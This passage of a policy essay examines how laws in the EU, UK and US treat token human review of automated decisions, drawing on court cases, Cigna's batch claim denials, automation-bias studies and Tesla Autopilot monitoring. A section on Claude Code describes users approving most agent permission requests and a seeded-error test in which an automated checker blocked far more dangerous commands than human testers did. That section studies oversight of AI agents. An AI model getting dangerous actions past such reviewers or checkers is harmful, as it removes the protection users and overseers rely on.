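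The penalty for failing to register an exempt system is less clear. It depends on national law, because Article 99 does not list this failure among the breaches that carry the €15 million maximum. However, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the European Parliament and Council allowed it to fine those companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. The AI Office could therefore impose a substantial fine on a large AI lab that sold a hiring tool based on its own model and did not register it. If a start-up built the same tool on the lab's model, a national authority would handle the case instead.

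### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, a provider of a listed system does not legally need the filter.

Some providers will not need to claim human review after that date either. If a company puts a system on the market before then, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to a recital, the company can even keep selling new copies of the same model. A ranking tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. But software companies update their products constantly, and would have to argue that no update was a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection in August 2030.

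### Predicting crime

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

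A detective with phone records that place a suspect near a burglary may use software to help assess the suspect's involvement. But if software names a likely burglar from age, debts and neighborhood, an officer's signature doesn't make the result lawful, because no facts link that person to a crime. The clause requires both a human assessment and independent evidence, and the evidence requirement makes perfunctory approval much less useful.

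The word "solely" may be the weaker point. A company could add an input that is neither profiling nor a personality trait and argue that the ban no longer applies, even if that input barely affects the score. GDPR Article 22 uses the same word in its rule on automated decisions and raises a similar problem.

A system that escapes the ban is normally still regulated. The European Commission expects most systems that fall under an exception to the bans to be high-risk, and Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes police software that assesses the risk of offending. A company that exaggerates the human assessment would therefore move its system from a ban to a category that will eventually require human oversight. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and a system that the police already use by then may not have to meet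 them until August 2030. Until those duties apply to a system, the Act does not require the police to give the officer who makes the human assessment enough training or authority to disagree with the software.

### AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organizations to disclose that an AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties less than two weeks before those duties took effect.

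The article does not define human review. An editor who spends two minutes on each text costs about €1.33 per text at €40 an hour, and a publisher who fears that an AI label will put readers off may consider that cheap. Readers cannot tell whether an unlabeled text was written by a journalist or by a chatbot whose output an editor skimmed. Publishers do not have to register when they rely on the clause.

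The requirement of editorial responsibility is the better safeguard. A publisher that wants to omit the label must accept responsibility for the text, which makes it harder to blame the software for a false or defamatory story. This gives the publisher a reason to pay for real checking even without an inspector. It works best for errors that somebody will complain about. A politician may notice a quotation that a chatbot invented, but perhaps nobody will notice a wrong detail about a pension reform.

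The clause covers only text. A publisher that uses a realistic AI-generated image, video or recording of a real person or event generally has to disclose that AI generated it, even if an editor has checked it.

### Oversight duties for high-risk systems

For the ranking version of the hiring tool, the Act divides the work of supervision between the provider and the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system. The provider's oversight measures under Article 14 must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

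- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A recruiter using the ranking tool would have to know, for example, that it tends to underrate people with unusual careers, and be able to invite someone from the bottom of the list. If the software deleted low-ranked applications before the recruiter saw them, it would be hard to argue that the recruiter could override its decisions.

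Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the employer using the tool, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A breach carries the same maximum fine as a breach of the provider's duties. Placing this duty on employers is an important strength of the Act, because they decide how many applications a recruiter handles and whether managers object when the recruiter rejects the software's advice.

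Both articles are still fairly easy to satisfy on paper. Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a recruiter who could override the ranking but never does may have all five abilities it lists. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 26(2) does not require employers to record how often staff disagree with the system, although a recruiter with ten seconds per application arguably lacks the "necessary support" it requires.

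Technical standards should eventually make the duties more precise. A provider that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the requirements they cover. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for human oversight, though researchers have begun to propose ways to test such oversight.

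### What exempt systems escape

When a provider uses the filter, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) applies. The employer also avoids duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months and telling applicants that the system helps make decisions about them. Rejected applicants lose the Act's right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

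The filter also exempts some public bodies and companies from assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. From December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete this assessment before they start using a system, but a welfare office that buys exempt software does not have to. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, so it could reveal nominal oversight before it harms anyone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was seeking comments on a draft template for these assessments until mid-January 2027.

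These exemptions are harmless for software that only files CVs. They matter if the provider gets them for the ranking version by selling it as a filing tool and claiming that people make the real decisions. Applicants then don't learn that a ranking exists, and recruiters have no right under the Act to training or to the authority to disagree with it, both of which could help make the provider's claim true.

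Even a provider that uses the filter honestly can run into this problem under condition (c). Suppose a company sells software that flags a welfare office's past decisions when they look unusual, and tells the office to have an official review each one properly. That instruction helps the software qualify for the exemption. But once the software is exempt, Article 26(2) does not require the office to give the official the time, training or authority to do the review. If the official changes every flagged decision without reviewing it properly, the provider can still say that it intended a proper review.

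The Act's AI literacy duty does cover staff who use exempt systems. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure their staff had a "sufficient level" of knowledge about AI. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and added that companies do not have to guarantee any specific level. A short online course for the welfare official might well satisfy the new duty.

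## Decisions that are not "solely automated"

The AI Act mostly classifies products before anyone uses them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions about particular people. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The word "solely" exempts decisions that are only partly automated.

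### What one signature could undo

The EU Court of Justice explained how Article 22 of the GDPR works in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The article prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

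Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and an officer signs the refusal without opening the file. On a literal reading, the decision was not solely automated because a person took part, so the bank needs none of the three exceptions and owes the applicant none of these safeguards, not even the right to ask for a human.

Under joint guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in February 2018, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), says the oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If software recommends a refusal and an officer weighs other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely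 automated.

Under the guidelines, organizations should also record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. An investigator can check this record, but the organization writes it, and a plan for careful review is poor evidence that the review takes place.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether the human reviews Uber said it carried out were real. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. It argued that people had made the decisions, because two members of its risk team had to agree before any deactivation. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

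The appeal court found Uber's human reviews to be only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) attributes that finding to Uber's failure to hear the drivers' side and to show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Three of the four drivers won, but the evidence in the other driver's case did not sufficiently show that Uber had been wrong to refuse the request for information, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

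The court expected Uber to prove that the review was meaningful, and Uber could not, so the court had no need to time the reviewers or count how often they disagreed with the software. Placing the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it has the records and a driver has almost none. It also means that adding a second reviewer does very little by itself to meet that burden, since two people who cannot properly question an accusation of fraud are not much better than one.

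Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, faced similar claims. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognized a right to such an explanation. The appeal, summarized in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, concerned Ola's "fraud probability score", its earning profiles of drivers and its allocation of journeys. The appeal court treated these as automated decisions too, although a fraud score does not by itself take work away from a driver.

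The drivers won access to information, which they could then use to fight for their jobs or pay. But in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### A score as the decision

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks and other companies. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

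If that argument had succeeded, the woman could have been left with no one obliged and able to explain her score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it because SCHUFA had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score were treated as only a "preparatory act". In December 2023, it ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

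The Amsterdam court had examined how Uber's reviewers worked. The EU court relied on outcomes instead. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, and the EU court adopted this description, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The EU court did not investigate what loan officers do.

Outcomes are much easier to collect than evidence of what a reviewer was thinking, and a bank cannot change them just by adding a reviewer's signature. But they can be misleading, since an officer who studies every file may still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because most of those people are bad risks. The EU court asked how much the score mattered, so it did not have to decide whether the officers were careless.

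The judgment leaves open how strong the reliance must be. A score that a lender weighs equally with income and existing debts might not count as a decision. A credit agency could also contractually forbid lenders to rely on the score alone, but this should not help it much if lenders do so anyway. Under the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter, by contrast, whether a task is preparatory depends first on the provider's stated purpose for the system.

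### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision setting out when organizations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

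The more practical change concerns contracts. At present, if a person could make a decision just as effectively, that can count against a company's claim that automating it was necessary. Under the proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposal to past cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that its contracts with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary.

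National governments kept the structure of Article 22 but accepted much of the change on contracts. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition with limited exemptions. The text governments discussed in May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that the possibility of a human making a decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organization should use the least intrusive one.

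The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament should settle its own in February, and negotiations can then begin, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). A draft report from two of Parliament's committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

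The change on contracts would probably reduce nominal human oversight. A lender that can openly automate its decisions has less reason to pay someone to sign them, and the applicant keeps the right to ask for human intervention afterward. Workers could still lose more than they gain, because the same package, as the Commission proposed it, would let employers refuse some requests for personal data, including requests meant to gather evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber drivers used such requests to build their case.

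### A warm body in the loop

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto doubt that EU law makes clear what the human is for, and argue that its rules often risk providing the appearance of oversight without its substance. They ask whether human intervention under the GDPR is supposed to work because somebody is present and accountable or because they can correct mistakes. They think the AI Act requires almost superhuman abilities of the people who supervise high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to involve qualified staff only when a user complains, by which time the automated removal of a post may already have done harm.

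They also question the assumption that people make better decisions. A rule that requires a human can entrench bad habits and exclude a well-designed system that makes fewer mistakes. They suggest that the EU consider shared definitions of oversight, intervention and review for all three laws, and that researchers test what human input achieves.

The Amsterdam ruling partly answers the question of what counts as human involvement under the GDPR, since the court looked for the power to correct mistakes and did not accept a person's mere presence as enough. But it took the drivers years of litigation to get that answer, and most people who receive an automated refusal will never sue. If the law itself defined human involvement, companies would at least know in advance what they have to provide.

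### Newer definitions

Several newer laws try to set a test for when human involvement exempts a decision. The British and Californian rules depend on what the person contributes, while those of New York City and Colorado depend on how much the software's output counts.

| Rule | A decision falls outside if | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There is "meaningful human involvement" in taking it | In force since 5 February 2026 |
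| California privacy regulations | A person understands the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | In force since 1 January 2026; companies already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The output is not the only factor, does not outweigh every other factor, and does not overrule other conclusions | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
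| Colorado's 2026 law | The technology does not materially influence it | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

The UK act replaced Article 22 in British law. It does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count, which could close loopholes quickly or open new ones.

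Britain also loosened its rules for solely automated decisions. Organizations may now make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if they inform people and let them comment on the decision, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less to gain from exaggerating its loan officers' role than an EU lender does.

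California's definition is the most precise of the four. The rules from its privacy agency cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A company avoids the rules only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who could override a ranking but never looks at the applications would fail this test, but might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

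However, the agency dropped an earlier draft that also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision. A California employer can now base its hiring mainly on a software ranking and stay outside the rules, provided that a recruiter reviews the ranking properly. The employer judges whether the review is proper, and the rules set no minimum time per case.

### Hiring tools in New York City

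New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, a phrase the city's consumer and worker protection department interpreted narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

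Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score, an interview, a work sample and a reference. The score does not outweigh any other criterion, so the employer needs no audit, even if the score is biased and often decides who gets the job. The employer chooses the weights, and outsiders can't see them.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) showed how this affects enforcement. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and candidate notices from 13 (about 3%).

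These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, others may use it but have concluded that their recruiters keep enough discretion that the law doesn't apply, and others may be ignoring the law. Unlike providers using the AI Act's filter, employers that consider themselves exempt don't have to publish that conclusion or register anywhere, so outsiders can't tell the three groups apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

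A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggested that some of the silence was noncompliance. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential noncompliance. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two about these tools in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about.

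### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome, so a ranking tool would still have been covered even if a person signed off on the decision. But the law exempted systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or detect patterns in past decisions, in wording much like the AI Act's filter.

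That law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one about automated decision-making technology. The new law drops many of the original duties to manage risks and mainly requires that people be told about the technology and given recourse, including human review, after an adverse decision. But it still applies when technology materially influences a decision that a person formally makes. An employer that wants to stay outside the law will have to argue that its software had little influence on the decision, even though it bought the software to improve its hiring.

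### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The clearest reported case of very fast human approval comes from American health insurance. Many states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on each claim was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or procedure necessary. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to reject.

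The doctors signed these denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents the reporters obtained. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit fifty at a time.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Part of this defense is fair. Matching codes is a narrow task, and a doctor may have little to add when an insurance plan plainly excludes a test. But a patient can still be billed for a test that their own doctor had good reason to order, and nobody can find that reason in 1.2 seconds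 without opening the file.

The PxDx case shows how easily a company can meet a requirement for human approval if nobody checks how the reviewers work. The public learned of the 1.2 seconds from leaked documents, not from a regulator's inspection. The case is not an example of an exemption clause, because having doctors in the loop did not take PxDx out of a stricter category of AI regulation.

Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their proposed class action proceed. Their insurance plans left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge found it plausible that signing off on the software's denials did not meet that requirement. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

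### State laws on insurers' use of AI

Several states have since tightened their rules. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional has to make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances, and regulators may inspect the software. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

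Arizona's wording fits the Cigna case best, because a doctor who submits fifty denials at once has not reviewed them individually. A doctor would also find it hard to satisfy California's rule in a second or two. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to report how long their doctors take, so a regulator still has to ask for the records.

The laws also don't protect many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules, and they cover most Americans with insurance through an employer.

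## How well people supervise automated systems

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each denial, so we can learn little from the case about what reviewers can do when they have enough time and a reason to disagree. Exemption clauses rest on the assumption that such reviewers would catch a system's errors. Researchers have tested that assumption on doctors, drivers and programmers. Most of the results are discouraging, although some experts did well with tools in their own field.

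### Rare errors

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even in short tasks. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

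Improving an AI system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A reviewer who missed errors at the rates Wolfe found would catch 84 errors if the system got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, but only seven if it got 10 wrong. The public would still be better off with the improved system, since three errors would get through instead of 16, but the firm would pay the same wages to catch far fewer errors. With ten-minute checks at €40 an hour, each error caught would cost about €80 with the worse system and €950 with the better one. So as its system improves, a firm has more reason to let reviewers approve cases without properly checking them.

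### Anchoring on the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested this on 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

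| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. The danger is probably smaller in a real clinic, where radiologists would soon distrust a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

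Later the same year, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study of 457 American clinicians who diagnosed patients with breathing problems from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

More recent trials use language models. In one from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors in the advice on three of the six cases, and those doctors scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the difference there was about 28 points.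 The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

The effect was smaller in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The 38 new mistakes are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was not wrong in every assessment, so its wrong estimates must have misled experts at a higher rate.

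People may not notice when AI makes their judgments less accurate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, but they could not reliably tell whether its influence was good or bad. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked everything may therefore be mistaken.

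Bad advice from people has a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as an AI's. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label, so a second human reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion may add less protection than it appears to.

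### Time pressure, lost skill and the cost of disagreeing

The FDA treats time-critical software more strictly because a hurried doctor cannot review it properly. *Stuck on Suggestions* offers some support for this. Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure. The sample was too small to test either result formally.

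Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to disagree with a system. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, using the AI made the doctors worse at catching adenomas it misses.

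Disagreeing with the software can also be risky for reviewers, because they have to justify a wrong override but can partly blame the software for a wrong approval. When Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories of support, clerks changed its choice in only 0.58% of cases. Explanations included the clerks' lack of time and fear of how their supervisors would react. In the United States, STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that the tool was used only to guide care, not to decide coverage. Experiments may underestimate this problem because volunteers have no supervisor or target to worry about.

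### Drivers at Level 2

A driver supervising a Level 2 car faces most of these difficulties at once, because the hazards the car misses are rare and leave little time to react. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, describes two month-long studies. In the first, 29 people drove Volvos and were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with the automation on. Drivers whose cars had the newest attention reminders were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the automation.

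In the second study, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road more often around each warning, so their supervision got worse while escalated warnings fell.

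Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, also found that drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when Level 2 automation was on. In experimental sessions reported in the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*, however, signs of a higher workload suggested that drivers may watch the road more closely under automation. Drivers may behave better in a test session than on an ordinary commute, which matters more for regulation.

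An IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW cars found no sign that Level 2 software prevented more crashes than distraction caused. Cars with Level 2 features crashed about as often as similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, cites the comparison. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

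### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Federal investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers about 500 feet. In 19 of those 59, it was visible for at least ten seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where the investigators examined drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

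The drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for paying attention, which at the time relied heavily on force applied to the steering wheel. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers with software that they could use so freely. Autosteer also switched off when a driver adjusted the steering, which the agency thought could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. The crash records show that a car can class its driver as engaged when the driver is not reacting to an obvious danger, but not how often supervision fails, because they leave out every driver who noticed a hazard in time.

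In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, for a software update. The update enlarged some warnings, made the attention checks stricter in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, so that a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would switch off the whole system and notice.

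NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update four months later. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listed 20 crashes of cars that had the update, nine of them frontal. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers could find no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. The 20 crashes alone do not prove that the update failed, since the letter does not compare crash rates before and after the update. The test results are more worrying, because a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can easily cover the camera.

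Almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A few drivers evidently still stop supervising altogether. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that NBC News had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. That is a small number for millions of cars, but few sleeping drivers are likely to be filmed.

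Cameras that track the driver's eyes work better than steering-wheel sensors, but they can still miss a distracted driver. The NTSB investigated a fatal crash in San Antonio in 2024 involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each, and each glance reset the timer for the next warning. The driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating program, gives its top ratings only to cars that detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, so a car that met this standard should have detected the pattern.

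### Approving an AI agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents get far more practice at approving things than most doctors or drivers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, which put the user in the loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

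Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off all requests or turned them off for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, called a *seeded error*. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

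The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding a human to the checker would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did not have their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product, so programmers at work may do better than the testers did, though they would have to do far better to match the checker.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated checker the default, so users no longer have to approve each action. A law that gave lighter treatment only to systems with a human in the loop would favor user approval, even though it caught far fewer dangerous commands than the checker did.

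The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but a person is more likely to think about a single important choice than about the latest in a long series of small ones.

### Ben Green's two objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that they fail in two ways. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies ask for. Second, by assuming that people can do it, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use flawed or controversial tools, and let officials and software companies blame the overseers for the results. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm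 at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

The second objection depends on the first, because if people reliably caught a tool's errors, a rule that relied on them would be right to make the tool more acceptable. The second objection is even stronger against exemption clauses, which remove other safeguards because a human is present.

The first objection is too sweeping, though much of the evidence above supports it. In a randomized trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, but they usually spotted these, and cardiologists with the AI made fewer errors overall. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it is better evidence that the AI helped the doctors than that the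 doctors were needed.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. The AI's help more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. These results suggest that human reviewers do not always miss an AI's rare errors. One likely reason is that the pathologist is still making a diagnosis, whereas a driver using Level 2 automation mostly waits for something to go wrong.

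### Whether people and AI do better together

An exemption clause makes most sense if a person and a machine together perform better than the machine alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments comparing people, AI and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations beat people alone but did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone.

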